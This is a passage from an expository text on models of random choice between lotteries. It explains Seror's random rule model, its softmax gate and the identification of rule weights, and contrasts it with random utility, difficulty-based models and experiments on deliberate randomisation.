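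The attention rules, "always left" and "always right", represent a person who looks at only one side of the screen. This is a narrow version of Simon's idea that people consider only some of their options. The rules can also represent hasty clicking.

Seven of the twelve rules do not use probabilities: the worst-outcome, best-outcome and midrange rules, the two salience rules and the two attention rules. None of the twelve computes an expected value.

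### From recommendations to a choice probability

A rule is active on a menu when it gives a strict recommendation. On the menu of L1 and L2 all twelve rules are active, while on the menu of L1 and L3 three are inactive. Each rule f has a weight q(f,A) on menu A, and the weights add up to 1. The model drops the inactive rules and rescales the remaining weights, so that the probability of choosing the left lottery is

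p(left,A) = (total weight of active rules that recommend left) / (total weight of all active rules).

In the random rule view, a person draws a rule at random and follows it. If the rule gives no recommendation, the person draws again until one does.

Consider a smaller library of seven rules, with the same weights on every menu.

| Rule | Weight | L1 or L2 | L1 or L3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | 0.2 | L1 | L1 |
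| Salience | 0.3 | L1 | L3 |
| Always left | 0.1 | L1 | L1 |
| Best outcome | 0.1 | L2 | L3 |
| Modal outcome | 0.1 | L2 | L1 |
| Regret | 0.1 | L2 | none |
| Always right | 0.1 | L2 | L3 |

On the menu of L1 and L2, every rule is active, and the three that recommend L1 have weights of 0.2, 0.3 and 0.1, so the probability of L1 is 0.6. On the menu of L1 and L3, the regret rule is inactive, so the active rules have a total weight of 0.9. Those that recommend L1 have a total weight of 0.4, so its probability is 0.4/0.9, or about 0.44.

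With constant weights, these rules respond oddly to changes in probability. If L2's chance of paying 12 dollars rises from 60% to 99%, every recommendation stays the same, and the person still chooses L1, the certain 5 dollars, 60% of the time. If the chance falls from 51% to 49%, L2's most likely amount drops to zero, so the modal-outcome rule switches to L1 and the regret rule becomes inactive. The probability of choosing L1 then jumps from 0.6 to about 0.78 (0.7/0.9). A random expected utility model with a spread of attitudes to risk would predict gradual change over the whole range. The random rule model can produce gradual change only if people shift between rules as the menu changes.

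### The gate

The model is testable only if it restricts how the rules' weights vary across menus. Without a restriction, it could fit any data. A researcher could give "always left" a weight equal to the observed share of left choices on each menu, give "always right" the rest, and reproduce every frequency exactly.

Seror imposes this restriction with a gate, a function that turns measurable features of the menu into weights. If z(A) is the list of features of menu A, each rule f has a score

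s(f,A) = α(f) + β(f)·z(A),

where α(f) is a constant and β(f) contains one coefficient for each feature. The gate then converts scores into weights with the softmax function:

q(f,A) = exp(s(f,A)) / Σ exp(s(g,A)),

where the sum runs over every rule g in the library. The exponential makes each weight positive, and the division makes them add up to 1. When the model drops inactive rules, the denominator cancels, so the relative weight of two active rules depends only on the difference between their scores.

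Suppose someone uses only the worst-outcome and best-outcome rules, and the probability of using each depends on one feature, the largest amount on the menu. The worst-outcome rule always has a score of 0. The best-outcome rule's score is 0.1 times the largest amount in dollars, minus 1. With L1 and L2 the largest amount is 12 dollars, so the scores are 0 and 0.2, and the person follows the best-outcome rule and takes L2 55% of the time. If L2's prize rises to 20 dollars, the best-outcome rule's score rises to 1 and the person takes L2 73% of the time. Each rule still leads to the same choice as before, so the whole increase comes from the gate.

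Seror's gate uses twelve features. Six are differences between the two lotteries in expected value, highest amount, lowest amount, variance, most likely amount and skewness (how lopsided a lottery is). The others are the expected value and standard deviation of each lottery, the largest absolute amount on the menu, and the difference in the number of possible amounts. Adding the same quantity to every rule's score changes nothing, so the model fixes one rule's score at zero. That leaves eleven rules with thirteen coefficients each, or 143 in all.

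The gate makes the weight on the attention rules hard to interpret. If "always left" and "always right" had all the weight, the probability of choosing left would be 1/(1 + e^(−d)), where d is the difference between their scores. This is the formula for logit noise, and because the features include both expected values, d could be proportional to the difference in expected value. Someone who compared expected values with logit noise would then appear in the model as a person who never looks at more than one side. Seror accepts that part of the weight on the attention rules may absorb prediction error. This is a serious qualification because these rules receive about half of all the weight in the main estimates.

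### Recovering the weights from choice frequencies

A single choice rarely reveals which rule produced it, because several rules usually recommend the same lottery. In the data Seror analyses, an average of 9.5 rules are active on each menu, and 5.8 of them recommend the more popular lottery. Information about the rules comes instead from comparing menus on which the same rules, with the same weights, recommend different sides.

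Suppose a library contains three rules, f, g and h, and two menus have identical features. On the first menu, f recommends left, g and h recommend right, and people choose left half the time, so f has a weight of 0.5. On the second menu, f and g recommend left, h recommends right, and people choose left 80% of the time, so the weights of f and g add up to 0.8. Only g changed its recommendation between the menus, so its weight is the increase of 0.3, which leaves 0.2 for h.

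In general, each menu supplies one equation. Let r be the odds of a left choice, which is the frequency of left divided by the frequency of right, and let ω(f) be the unscaled weight of rule f. Then

Σ ω(f) over active rules that recommend left − r × Σ ω(f) over active rules that recommend right = 0.

In the example, the odds are 1 and 4, so the equations are ω(f) − ω(g) − ω(h) = 0 and ω(f) + ω(g) − 4ω(h) = 0. Any weights in the ratio 5 to 3 to 2 satisfy both.

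The equations from all menus with the same features form a matrix with one row for each menu and one column for each rule. An entry is 1 if the rule recommends left, −r if it recommends right and 0 if it is inactive. Seror's identification theorem shows that, if the model is correct, the frequencies determine the relative weights uniquely if and only if the rank of this matrix (the number of independent equations) is one less than the number of rules.

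The rank can be at most one below the number of rules, because any multiple of the true weights satisfies every equation. At that maximum, these multiples are the only solutions, and only the true weights add up to 1. If the rank is lower, the weights can also change in another way and still satisfy every equation. Because the true weights are all positive, a small enough change keeps them positive, so a different set of weights fits equally well. With only the first menu in the example, weights of 0.5, 0.1 and 0.4 would fit as well as 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2.

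A rule's weight can be estimated even if the rule always picks the same side. Suppose the library contains the worst-outcome rule and the two attention rules, "always left" and "always right". If people choose left 80% of the time when the left lottery has the better worst outcome and 30% of the time when the right one does, "always left" has a weight of 0.3, the worst-outcome rule has 0.5 and "always right" has 0.2. But if two rules agree on every menu, their weights cannot be estimated separately. For example, an experiment that uses only lotteries with one or two possible amounts cannot distinguish the two disappointment rules, however many choices it collects.

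With the full library, the researcher needs eleven independent equations from menus with identical features to find the weights for that combination of features. To recover the gate, the researcher repeats this for other combinations and studies how the weights change. The logarithm of rule f's weight relative to that of a baseline rule with a score of zero is α(f) + β(f)·z(A), which is linear in the unknown coefficients. With one feature, two different values are enough. With d features, the researcher needs d + 1 combinations that do not all lie on one hyperplane (a line when d = 2, a plane when d = 3).

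Suppose the only feature is the largest amount, and rule f has 2.5 times the baseline rule's weight when that amount is 10 dollars and 5 times when it is 20. The logarithm of the weight ratio rises by 0.69 over those 10 dollars, so the coefficient is 0.069 per dollar. With this coefficient, the gate gives a ratio of 10 when the largest amount is 30 dollars. If the actual ratio at 30 dollars were 3, the linear score would be wrong.

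The two-step estimator applies the same procedure to imperfect data. It first uses least squares to find the weights that come closest to satisfying the equations for each group of menus, then regresses the logarithms of those weights on the features. Seror proves that the estimates converge to the true values as the number of repetitions of every menu grows, if no choice probability is 0 or 1 and the two rank conditions hold. The errors are approximately normal in large samples, so a researcher can compute standard errors for the weights.

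Seror applied this method to 9,831 pairs of lotteries from a large online data set. Hardly any two menus shared all twelve features, so Seror sorted the menus into 50 groups with similar features. Of these, 41 groups met the rank condition. Only 12 were necessary, because the gap in expected value adds no information beyond the two expected values. This grouping goes beyond the theorem, which assumes that all the menus in a group share exactly the same weights. If the weights vary within a group, the estimator may attribute a difference in frequency to a rule changing sides when people actually changed how often they used the rules.

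The data gave less support to the second step, which assumes that the logarithms of the weights are linear in the features. Seror could test this assumption because there were more groups than coefficients, and the test rejected it at the 1% level for nine of the eleven rules. The first step does not depend on linearity, so it could be kept with a more flexible gate. For the main results, Seror chose the gate's coefficients by minimising the mean squared error of the predicted frequencies, and the resulting weights correlate only moderately with those from the two-step method.

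The frequencies in that data set also combine many people's choices, so the weights may partly reflect differences between people rather than each person switching between rules. The theorem also applies to one person's choices, but using it that way would require that person to choose many times from each of many menus.

### The case for the view

Seror's main argument is that the model explains choice frequencies by named procedures. If people choose L2 more often after its prize rises, then under the model they have switched from, say, the worst-outcome rule to the best-outcome rule. A researcher can then check whether they make the same switch on other menus with large prizes, or whether their response times and the information they look at fit the rule.

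The rules' recommendations are also observable, whereas the rankings in a random utility model are hidden. Different mixtures of rankings can produce the same choice frequencies, as in Fishburn's example, but in a random rule model that meets the rank condition, the frequencies determine a unique set of weights. Much of this advantage comes from fixing the list of rules in advance, because a random utility model restricted to a short list of known rankings would often have a unique solution too.

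Another advantage is that the rules have no preference parameters. A researcher who fits cumulative prospect theory can adjust the value function to match the data, whereas the worst-outcome rule recommends L1 over L2 whatever people choose. Seror argues that this constrains the model, which can fit frequencies only through the pattern of agreement and disagreement among the rules and through systematic changes in their weights. But the model is flexible in how it selects rules, because the gate has 143 coefficients, while a simple version of prospect theory with logit noise needs only three. Even with that many coefficients, the model cannot fit arbitrary data. When Seror shuffled the frequencies among menus, the fitted model did no better than a constant prediction.

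The model also does not require transitivity, because even a single rule can produce cyclic choices. Suppose lottery a pays 3 dollars for sure, b pays 6 with probability 0.4 and otherwise 2, and c pays 4 with probability 0.6 and otherwise 1. When the lotteries are independent, a pays more than b 60% of the time, b pays more than c 64% of the time, and c pays more than a 60% of the time. In each pair, the lottery that usually pays more has a median regret of zero and the other has a median regret of 1 dollar. A person using the median-regret rule therefore chooses a over b, b over c and c over a.

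Someone who always used the median-regret rule would have p(a,b) + p(b,c) + p(c,a) = 3, above the maximum of 2 that the triangle inequality allows. The sum would still exceed 2 if the person used the rule on more than a third of occasions and divided the rest equally between "always left" and "always right". No random utility model could produce those frequencies. Being able to produce them is an advantage for random rule models only if people do violate the inequality. If people rarely do, the data give more support to a model that forbids violations, because it makes the riskier prediction.

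### A library chosen by hand

Critics can reply that the results depend on which rules the researcher includes. A rule that people use but the researcher omits cannot receive a weight. Sometimes the data would reveal the omission. If the library in the example had contained only f and h, the first menu would require equal weights and the second would require f to have four times the weight of h. No weights satisfy both, so the researcher would know that something was missing. But if the library had contained, in place of g, another rule that made the same choices on both menus, that rule would have received g's weight of 0.3. The model would have fit perfectly, and the researcher would have attributed those choices to the wrong rule.

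Omitting the expected-value rule could easily cause this kind of error. The rule has no parameters, and people who use it would choose L2 over L1. Seven of the rules in the library also select L2, so these people's choices could raise the estimated weight of best-outcome, modal-outcome or regret rules. Probability weighting is missing for a different reason. Seror (2026) explains in *How Many Mechanisms?* that a rule based on distorted probabilities would need an estimated curvature, which would blur the line between simple rules and utility models.

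The wording of each rule also matters. *How Many Mechanisms?* uses a library of eight rules. Its regret rule compares only the largest amount a person might miss out on with each lottery. On the menu of L1 and L3, those amounts are $15 and $3, so the rule picks L3. The median-regret rule picks L1, and the regret rule in *A Random Rule Model* gives no recommendation. All three are reasonable readings of "avoid regret", but regret theory does not favor any of them, because it weighs regrets together with the value of the amounts.

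The two papers also define an active rule differently. In *How Many Mechanisms?*, a rule is active only if it strictly recommends the observed choice. This definition works for sorting past choices by the rules that could explain them, but it can't be used for prediction because it requires knowing the choice first.

Seror's companion paper answers the objection by testing smaller libraries. It selects the best set of rules of a given size using half the participants, then checks how well that set accounts for the other half's choices. Salience, modal outcome and regret together preserve most of the pattern found with the full library. In *A Random Rule Model*, Seror also swapped each rule's recommendations between menus of similar complexity, and the predictions became much less accurate. These checks show that the recommendations help predict choices and that the findings do not need every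 rule in the library. They can't show what would happen if the library included a rule that nobody had thought to add. Other researchers have proposed quite different lists, with rules such as the priority heuristic, which checks a lottery's features in a fixed order.

When a random rule model fails, people may not be choosing by rules, or they may be using rules missing from the model's set. Applied random utility models have a similar problem, because a researcher must choose a utility function and a form of noise. The general random utility model avoids this problem by allowing every possible ranking of the options, so a single violation of the Block–Marschak conditions rules out the whole class.

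## Other explanations: hard comparisons and deliberate randomisation

People with one stable ranking of the lotteries and no list of rules can also give inconsistent answers. They may often misjudge pairs that are hard to compare, or they may vary their answers on purpose.

### Hard comparisons

With logit noise, the randomness of a choice depends only on the utility gap between the two lotteries. Two questions from Agranov and Ortoleva's experiment, which had 80 participants and used tokens worth 5 cents each, suggest that ease of comparison also matters. One question offered a certain 98 tokens or a certain 103, and nobody switched when it came up three times. Another offered an even chance of 10 or 90 tokens against a lottery paying 32, 45, 45 or 56 with equal chances, and 45% of people switched. The gap in expected value was about 5 tokens both times. A cautious person might value the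 two lotteries in the second question almost equally, which would explain some of the switching, but the options in the first question are also much easier to compare.

In *Is Complexity the Problem?*, Si (2026) sets out three classes of model that differ in how much the difficulty of a comparison can vary. In each class, every option has a fixed utility u, and a function F turns utilities into a choice probability. The term d(a,b) measures how hard options a and b are to compare.

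| Model | Probability of choosing a over b | Matching condition | If p(a,b) = 0.9 and p(b,c) = 0.7, p(a,c) must exceed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scalability | F(u(a), u(b)), rising in u(a) and falling in u(b) | Strong stochastic transitivity | 0.9 |
| Moderate utility | F([u(a) − u(b)] / d(a,b)), where d behaves like a distance | Moderate stochastic transitivity | 0.7 |
| Weak utility | The same formula, but d need not behave like a distance | Weak stochastic transitivity | 0.5 |

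Logit noise is a special case of simple scalability. In moderate utility, "behaves like a distance" means that d(a,c) is at most d(a,b) + d(b,c), so two options that are each easy to compare with a third can't be very hard to compare with each other. Weak utility has no such limit. When a researcher observes every pair, each of the three models is equivalent to its own form of stochastic transitivity. All three forms apply when a person chooses a over b and b over c at least half the time, and they differ in how often that person must then choose a over c.

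Take L1 (5 dollars for sure), L2 (a 60% chance of 12 dollars) and an improved L2 with a 70% chance of 12 dollars. Suppose a cautious person picks L1 over the improved L2 55% of the time, and the improved L2 over the original 99% of the time because that comparison is easy. Simple scalability then implies that the person picks L1 over the original L2 more than 99% of the time, which is hard to believe when they barely favour L1 over a slightly better lottery. If they actually pick L1 over the original L2 60% of the time, moderate utility can explain it. With a logit curve for F, it is enough that the two versions of L2 are about 22 times easier to compare with each other than either is with L1.

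Random utility can explain these frequencies too, because 0.55 + 0.99 + 0.40 is 1.94, just under the triangle inequality's limit of 2. Si's results imply that, for pairs drawn from five or fewer options, any frequencies produced by moderate utility can also be produced by some random utility model.

Weak utility forbids majority cycles, which both random utility and random rules allow. It does allow someone to pick a over b and b over c 90% of the time but a over c only 60% of the time, if a and c are very hard to compare. The triangle sum is then 0.9 + 0.9 + 0.4 = 2.2, so no random utility model fits. The sum can't exceed 2.5 under weak utility, but it can reach 3 for someone who always uses the median-regret rule.

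Researchers can also measure difficulty separately from preference. Si describes an approach by Enke and Shubatt, who asked people which of two lotteries had the higher expected value instead of which they wanted. If people make more errors on one pair than on another with the same gap in expected value, the first pair is harder to compare.

### Difficulty or different tastes?

Few experiments collect enough repetitions from one person to test these conditions, so researchers often pool answers across people. Si asks when pooled frequencies that violate simple scalability could come from people who each satisfy it but have different tastes. For three options, this is possible whenever the triangle inequality holds. For up to six options, this test is equivalent to checking whether the pooled choices between pairs fit random utility.

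Si applied the test to two existing data sets, neither of which involves lotteries. In John Clithero's experiment, 31 people chose once between every pair of 17 snacks. In the other, by Ekta Prashnani and colleagues, people judged which of two distorted images looked more like an original, and each of the 4,800 comparisons received 40 responses. The table shows how often sets of three or five options violated each model.

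| Model | Snacks, sets of three | Snacks, sets of five | Images, sets of three | Images, sets of five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simple scalability | 41.8% | 99.0% | 29.8% | 92.6% |
| Moderate utility | 10.7% | 57.7% | 3.4% | 24.6% |
| Weak utility | 4.0% | 26.4% | 0.9% | 7.3% |
| Simple scalability with different tastes | 0% | 0% | 0.1% | 0.7% |

84% of people chose KitKat over M&M's and 58% chose M&M's over Fruit Snacks, but only 61% chose KitKat over Fruit Snacks. This might be because KitKat and Fruit Snacks are hard to compare. But the same figures would arise if about half the group preferred chocolate, the other half preferred fruit, and most people preferred KitKat to M&M's. A separate task supports the second explanation. Clithero asked people ten times whether they preferred each snack to a 3 Musketeers bar. Nine people always said yes to Fruit Snacks and no to M&M's, and six always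 said the reverse.

The different-tastes model fit better than weak utility even though it allows fewer patterns. If the frequencies for three options were random numbers, different tastes would fit 67% of the time and weak utility 75%. For five options, they would fit 4.8% and 11.7% of the time.

The perfect score on snacks is still weaker support for random utility than it seems. Each person answered each question once, so if everyone's answers were transitive, the pooled frequencies had to fit random utility. Some of the other models' violations may also be sampling error, since a 58% share is only 18 people out of 31. Si's results are a good reason not to infer hard comparisons from pooled data. They are much weaker evidence about lotteries, where the same person often chooses differently when a question is repeated.

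### Randomising on purpose

In 1985 the economist Mark Machina proposed that people with stable preferences might choose randomly because they prefer a mixture of the options to either one. Dong and Liu (2019), in *Stochastic Choice*, recount Machina's example of a mother who has one treat and two children. She would rather toss a coin than give the treat to either child, so the child who gets it varies from day to day even though her preference stays the same.

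Expected utility leaves no room for this. If someone takes a with probability q and b otherwise, the plan is worth qU(a) + (1 − q)U(b). This is a straight line in q, so unless the two options tie, the best plan is always to take the better one. Machina's idea requires a value that curves. A simple way to get one is to add a bonus for balance, kq(1 − q), which is largest at an even split. The best plan is then

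q = 1/2 + [U(a) − U(b)] / (2k),

provided that this lies between 0 and 1. With square-root utility and k = 1, a person would choose L1 over L2 58% of the time. The frequency rises smoothly with the utility gap, as it does with logit noise. Si points out that models of this kind satisfy simple scalability when there are two options, so choice frequencies from pairs may not reveal whether the randomness is intended.

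Agranov and Ortoleva therefore changed the way they repeated the questions. After the spaced repetitions, participants answered seven questions three times in a row, knowing that each would be repeated. The experimenters paid for one randomly selected round, so participants could not combine winnings from several rounds. Even so, 71% changed their answer at least once, almost always on the four questions where no option was obviously better. In a smaller experiment with a single question and ten times the stakes, 13 of 26 students switched.

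Participants also seemed to plan their answers. On the hard questions they took a median of 7 seconds over the first of the three repetitions and 2 seconds over each of the others, about as long as it takes to move the mouse. Two assistants classified the written explanations of 52 people who had switched on consecutive repetitions. They judged that 41 of them (79%) had switched deliberately, 6 had changed their minds and 1 was indifferent. About 70% of the deliberate switchers mentioned hedging, diversification or differences in risk. One wrote, "I wanted to increase my chances of getting more tokens with varied options." This reasoning is mistaken when only one round counts, because mixing two lotteries never gives a better chance of a large prize than the better of the two. People can therefore randomise on purpose without the kind of preference Machina described.

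Random utility and random rules can both explain these switches if people draw a new utility function or a new rule every few seconds. Agranov and Ortoleva acknowledge that their test counts against random utility only if the person's mood and information stay the same across consecutive repetitions.

Paying to randomise is harder to explain with either model. On one repetition of each question, participants could pay a token to have a simulated coin choose for them, and 29% did so at least once. Nobody should do this under random expected utility, because a coin toss between two lotteries is never worth more than the better lottery, even before the fee. Someone following the worst-outcome or best-outcome rule has no reason to pay either, because the toss cannot raise the worst or best possible outcome above what they could get by choosing a lottery directly.

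People who plan to randomise could also leave a pattern in the order of their answers. Someone who faces the same choice three times and makes a separate 50–50 draw each time will give three identical answers a quarter of the time, but someone determined to try both lotteries will never give three identical answers.

### Intention or error?

People often randomise when an experiment invites them to. *Revealed Preferences for Randomization* (Agranov and Ortoleva, 2022) describes a study by Feldman and Rehbeck in which about 95% of people chose a mixture of lotteries at least once. It also describes a German university admissions system that asked applicants for several rankings of universities and used one at random. There, 14% of applicants gave contradictory rankings. But Agranov and Ortoleva accept that changing preferences and mistakes also make choices random, so the question is how much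 of the ordinary switching on spaced repetitions is intentional.

Alós-Ferrer, Buckenmaier and colleagues (2025) argue in *Why Is Choice Stochastic?* that very little choice is stochastic. They first re-examined the 2017 experiment, which had reported that differences in expected utility explained little of the switching. The hard questions had gaps in expected value of 0 to 7.25 tokens, and the easy ones had gaps of 15 to 60. Because the statistical analysis already included the labels "hard" and "easy", those labels captured most of the effect of the gap. Using 30 new pairs that filled the range between the two groups, they found that people switched more when the expected utilities were closer.

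Their first experiment also tested directly whether people were randomising on purpose. If so, how often they chose each lottery when a question was repeated should have resembled the probabilities they picked when they could randomise explicitly. In the experiment, 103 students in Zurich answered 37 questions four times each, with the repetitions spaced apart. They then saw each pair of lotteries again and chose an urn that would select the first lottery with probability 0, 1/4, 1/2, 3/4 or 1.

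The students chose a genuine mixture in 945 cases, and it matched their earlier choice frequency in 15% of them. If they had made each earlier choice by tossing a coin weighted to match the mixture, about 41% of the cases would have matched, since four tosses often miss the exact proportion. In 61% of the 945 cases, the student had earlier given the same answer all four times. In about half the cases where students had switched earlier, they declined to mix when they had the chance. Students who switched more did tend to mix more, but being close to indifferent between the options could cause both.

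In a third experiment, 221 people online could randomise their choice with a coin toss. They chose the coin toss 12% of the time when it was free and 4.5% of the time when it cost between 10 and 50 pence, and three-quarters of them never paid for one. By comparison, they gave inconsistent answers to 32% of the questions that they faced four times without a coin.

Adeney (2026), in *Motivating Mixtures*, tested whether people who choose a mixture of lotteries strictly prefer it. In the first part, 900 online participants could mix two lotteries in any proportion. In the second, they divided the weight between one of the original lotteries and their own mixture. Suppose someone chose 70% of *a* and 30% of *b*, and was then offered *a* and that mixture. If they strictly preferred the mixture, they should put all the weight on it. If the 70% reflected a noisy preference for *a*, they should put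 more than half the weight on *a*. Among genuine mixtures, fewer than 15% fitted a strict preference for mixing, while 75% to 80% fitted noisy choice. The first figure is lower than random answers would produce, and the second is higher. So even an explicit choice to mix often doesn't reflect the strict preference for mixing that Machina described.

Two replications of the 2017 experiment favour deliberate randomisation, but neither shows convincingly how much of the switching is deliberate. Manghi, Di Cagno and Coricelli (2025), in *Beyond Noise*, used new lotteries and found that switching on hard pairs fell from 38% when repetitions were spaced to 27% when they were consecutive. They treat the switching that remains as deliberate. However, there were four spaced repetitions and only three consecutive ones, so the spaced repetitions gave more chances to switch. Someone who always had a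 90% chance of picking their favourite would switch in 34% of sets of four and 27% of sets of three. Manghi and colleagues also found that switching depended on the chances of the best and worst prizes. They suggest that attention moves between these features, an account close to a random rule model.

Adamo and Coricelli, in *Deliberate Stochastic Choice*, recorded mouse movements and found that 84% of people switched on spaced repetitions and 65% on consecutive ones. On consecutive repetitions, mouse paths to the chosen lottery were much straighter after the first answer, which fits people planning their answers at the start. On spaced repetitions, the paths stayed equally curved. Adamo and Coricelli interpret this as people balancing their answers over time, but fresh, noisy decisions each time could produce the same average paths.

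Dong and Liu instead compared how well models fit choices. In their model, people value a random plan by averaging the two lotteries' payments in each possible state of the world. If lottery a pays 10 dollars on heads and lottery b pays 10 dollars on tails, people value choosing each half the time as if it paid a certain 5 dollars, even though they will receive 10 or nothing. Depending on the random utility model they compared it with, their model fitted significantly better for 30% to 89% of people and worse for at most 2%. This suggests that hedging is a useful way to describe the choices, but it is weaker evidence that people intend to randomise than the urn experiment, in which people were asked directly what mixture they wanted.

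Together, the experiments suggest that some people randomise deliberately when the repetition is obvious, but that most switching is unintended when the repetitions are spaced out. Choice frequencies from consecutive repetitions may therefore measure something different from frequencies from the same people when the questions are far apart.

### Attention rules as a coin toss

Both explanations affect how to interpret the attention rules in a random rule model. Suppose "always left" and "always right" have a combined weight of w, split equally, and every rule is active. If the other rules together favour L1 with probability r, the model predicts that the person chooses L1 with probability

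(1 − w)r + w/2.

A person who decided in the usual way with probability 1 − w and otherwise tossed a coin would produce the same frequency. With r = 0.8, raising w from 0.2 to 0.6 lowers the probability of choosing L1 from 0.74 to 0.62. A weak utility model with a logit curve gives the same two probabilities if the comparison becomes slightly more than twice as difficult.

If the weight on the attention rules rises on hard menus, people may be looking at only one side, a form of limited consideration. But they may equally be looking at both sides and misjudging them more often, or deliberately randomising. Only 4 of the 103 students in Zurich switched on a pair where one lottery dominated the other, so w must be close to zero on such menus. But noise should also be low there because the comparison is easy, so this result doesn't distinguish between the explanations.

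Swapping the lotteries' positions is a partial test. Noise should not depend on position, whereas under the attention rules the swap changes a lottery's choice frequency by the difference between the weights on "always left" and "always right". If those weights are equal, the swap has no effect and the test cannot distinguish the attention rules from noise. Records of where people look would be more informative, since someone following "always left" has no need to read the lottery on the right.

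## Where the two models predict the same frequencies and where they differ

Some rules score each lottery without reference to the other options, and so rank lotteries just as a utility function does. The worst-outcome rule, for example, scores L1, L2 and L3 at 5, 0 and 2 dollars, so it ranks them L1, L3, L2. If two lotteries have equal scores, a fixed ranking can break the tie. A person who draws one of these rules on each occasion, with the same weights on every menu, therefore draws a ranking from a fixed distribution, as in a random utility model.

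Formally, a random utility model is a random rule model whose library consists of rankings, because every ranking is a deterministic rule. The two models' predictions can differ only if the library contains rules that are not rankings, or if the weights depend on the menu.

### Rules that amount to rankings

Suppose someone uses the worst-outcome, best-outcome and modal-outcome rules equally often.

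| Rule | Ranking, best first | L1 or L2 | L1 or L3 | L2 or L3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worst outcome | L1, L3, L2 | L1 | L1 | L3 |
| Best outcome | L3, L2, L1 | L2 | L3 | L3 |
| Modal outcome | L2, L1, L3 | L2 | L1 | L2 |

This person chooses L2 over L1, L1 over L3 and L3 over L2, each with probability 2/3. The majority choices form a cycle, but the three probabilities add up to 2, the most that the triangle inequality allows, so a random utility model fits.

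The random utility model that fits can be a standard one. Suppose a second person maximises expected utility, where the utility of an amount of money is that amount raised to the power k, and k takes the values 0.1, 1 and 4 equally often. This person ranks the lotteries L1, L3, L2 when k is 0.1; L2, L1, L3 when k is 1; and L3, L2, L1 when k is 4. The rules produce the same rankings, so the two people have identical choice probabilities on every menu of L1, L2 and L3. Repeating these choices, however many times, would not show which person compares worst outcomes and which maximises expected utility.

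A cycle like this one needs at least three rankings, unless two rankings have exactly equal weights. *Dual Random Utility Maximisation* (Manzini and Mariotti, 2016) analyses a person who switches between only two. If one ranking has a weight of 0.7, every choice probability on every menu is 0, 0.3, 0.7 or 1. In pairs, the majority choice always follows the ranking with the larger weight, so majority choices are transitive. Someone who mixed only the worst-outcome and best-outcome rules in fixed proportions would therefore be easy to recognise, because their choice frequencies would cluster around the same few values whatever the lotteries.

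### Small changes in payoffs

The two people whose choice frequencies matched on L1, L2 and L3 can differ on new lotteries. If the prize in L2 rises from 12 to 13 dollars, the choice under each of the three rules stays the same, and the rule user still picks L3 over L2 two-thirds of the time. But the expected utility maximiser now prefers L2 to L3 when k is 4, so the frequency of L3 falls to one-third.

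That fall is abrupt because k has only three values. With a continuous spread of attitudes to risk, the choice frequency changes gradually. The table shows how often a person chooses L2 over the certain 5 dollars as L2's prize changes, with the probability of winning it fixed at 0.6. In the first model, k is equally likely to take any value between 0 and 2. The second model is the mixture of three rules with equal weights.

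| Prize in L2 | Random expected utility | Three rules |
|---|---|---|
| 4 dollars | 0% | 0% |
| 6 dollars | 0% | 67% |
| 8 dollars | 46% | 67% |
| 12 dollars | 71% | 67% |
| 20 dollars | 82% | 67% |
| 100 dollars | 91% | 67% |

Under the rule mixture, the predicted frequency of choosing L2 jumps when the prize passes 5 dollars, because the best-outcome and modal-outcome rules both switch to L2 there. Raising the prize further does not change the predicted frequency.

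Both columns come from random utility models, since each of the three rules scores lotteries separately. The table therefore compares a mixture of crude utility functions with a mixture of smooth ones. A long plateau in real data would be evidence against random expected utility with a wide spread of k, but not against random utility in general. A smooth curve would be evidence against rules with fixed weights, but not against rules with a gate.

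### Dominated lotteries

Choices of dominated lotteries also don't cleanly distinguish the two kinds of model, because each kind can allow or exclude them depending on its specification. Among random utility models, logit noise produces such choices and random expected utility does not. Among random rule models, it depends on the rules. The worst-outcome and best-outcome rules never strictly favour a dominated lottery, because the dominating lottery's worst and best amounts are at least as high. The modal-outcome rule, which goes by the most likely amount, can favour one. For example, a lottery that pays 10 dollars with probability 0.4 and 1 dollar otherwise dominates a lottery that pays 10 dollars with probability 0.4, 1 dollar with probability 0.3 and nothing with probability 0.3. The most likely amount is 1 dollar in the first lottery and 10 dollars in the second, so the rule picks the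 second.

The attention rules ignore dominance. With half of the total weight, split equally between left and right, they would make a person choose the dominated lottery at least a quarter of the time. A model that fits the Zurich students' choices therefore needs a gate that nearly switches these rules off when one lottery dominates the other.

### Rules that compare options state by state

A mixture of rules can produce choice frequencies that no random utility model can produce when how a rule evaluates one option depends on the other option, as the median-regret rule's cycle showed. The clearest examples use acts, which specify a payment for each possible state of the world instead of a list of amounts and probabilities. In these examples, the state is the ball drawn from an urn containing three equally likely balls, and the payments are in dollars.

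| Act | Ball 1 | Ball 2 | Ball 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0 | 1 | 3 |
| B | 1 | 3 | 0 |
| C | 3 | 0 | 1 |

Under the regret rule in Seror's *Decision Rules in Choice Under Risk* (2026), a person compares the largest gain they could miss by taking each act and picks the act for which that gain is smaller. Taking A instead of B misses 1 dollar on ball 1 and 2 dollars on ball 2, so the largest missed gain is 2 dollars. Taking B instead of A misses 3 dollars on ball 3, so the person picks A. Under the same rule, they pick B over C and C over A.

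If a person follows this rule with probability w and otherwise tosses a fair coin, the probabilities of those three choices sum to 3(1 + w)/2. As with the median-regret rule, the triangle inequality fails when w exceeds 1/3. The salience rule in the same paper looks only at the state where the two payments contrast most. It makes the same choices on these acts as the regret rule, so w can be the combined probability of following either rule.

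The violation may not show in the choice frequencies if the person also uses other rules. Applied ball by ball, the median-regret rule reverses the cycle, picking B over A, C over B and A over C. Someone who used it as often as the worst-forgone-gain rule would choose each act in every pair half the time, as would someone tossing a coin.

All three acts pay 0, 1 or 3 dollars with equal probability. If an experimenter showed only the amounts and their chances, A, B and C would be the same lottery, and the rule could not produce a cycle. The cycle depends on showing people what each act pays for each ball. If each act had its own urn, the largest forgone gain would be 3 dollars whichever act a person chose, so the rule would not favor either act in a pair. Seror points out that any two lotteries can be written as acts on a common set of states, but there is usually more than one way to do this,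 and the regret rule's choice can depend on which way the researcher uses.

People who care only about amounts and probabilities are indifferent among the three acts, so their choices may mean little. If every payment from B rises by 10 cents, B first-order stochastically dominates A, and these people are no longer indifferent between the two. The rule still picks A, because the worst forgone gain is now 2.10 dollars for A and 2.90 dollars for B.

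### Larger menus

A rule can violate random utility on a menu of three options even when its choices between pairs are transitive. One example uses three options whose payoffs depend on the same coin toss.

| Option | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Sure amount | 4 | 4 |
| Heads bet | 9 | 0 |
| Tails bet | 0 | 10 |

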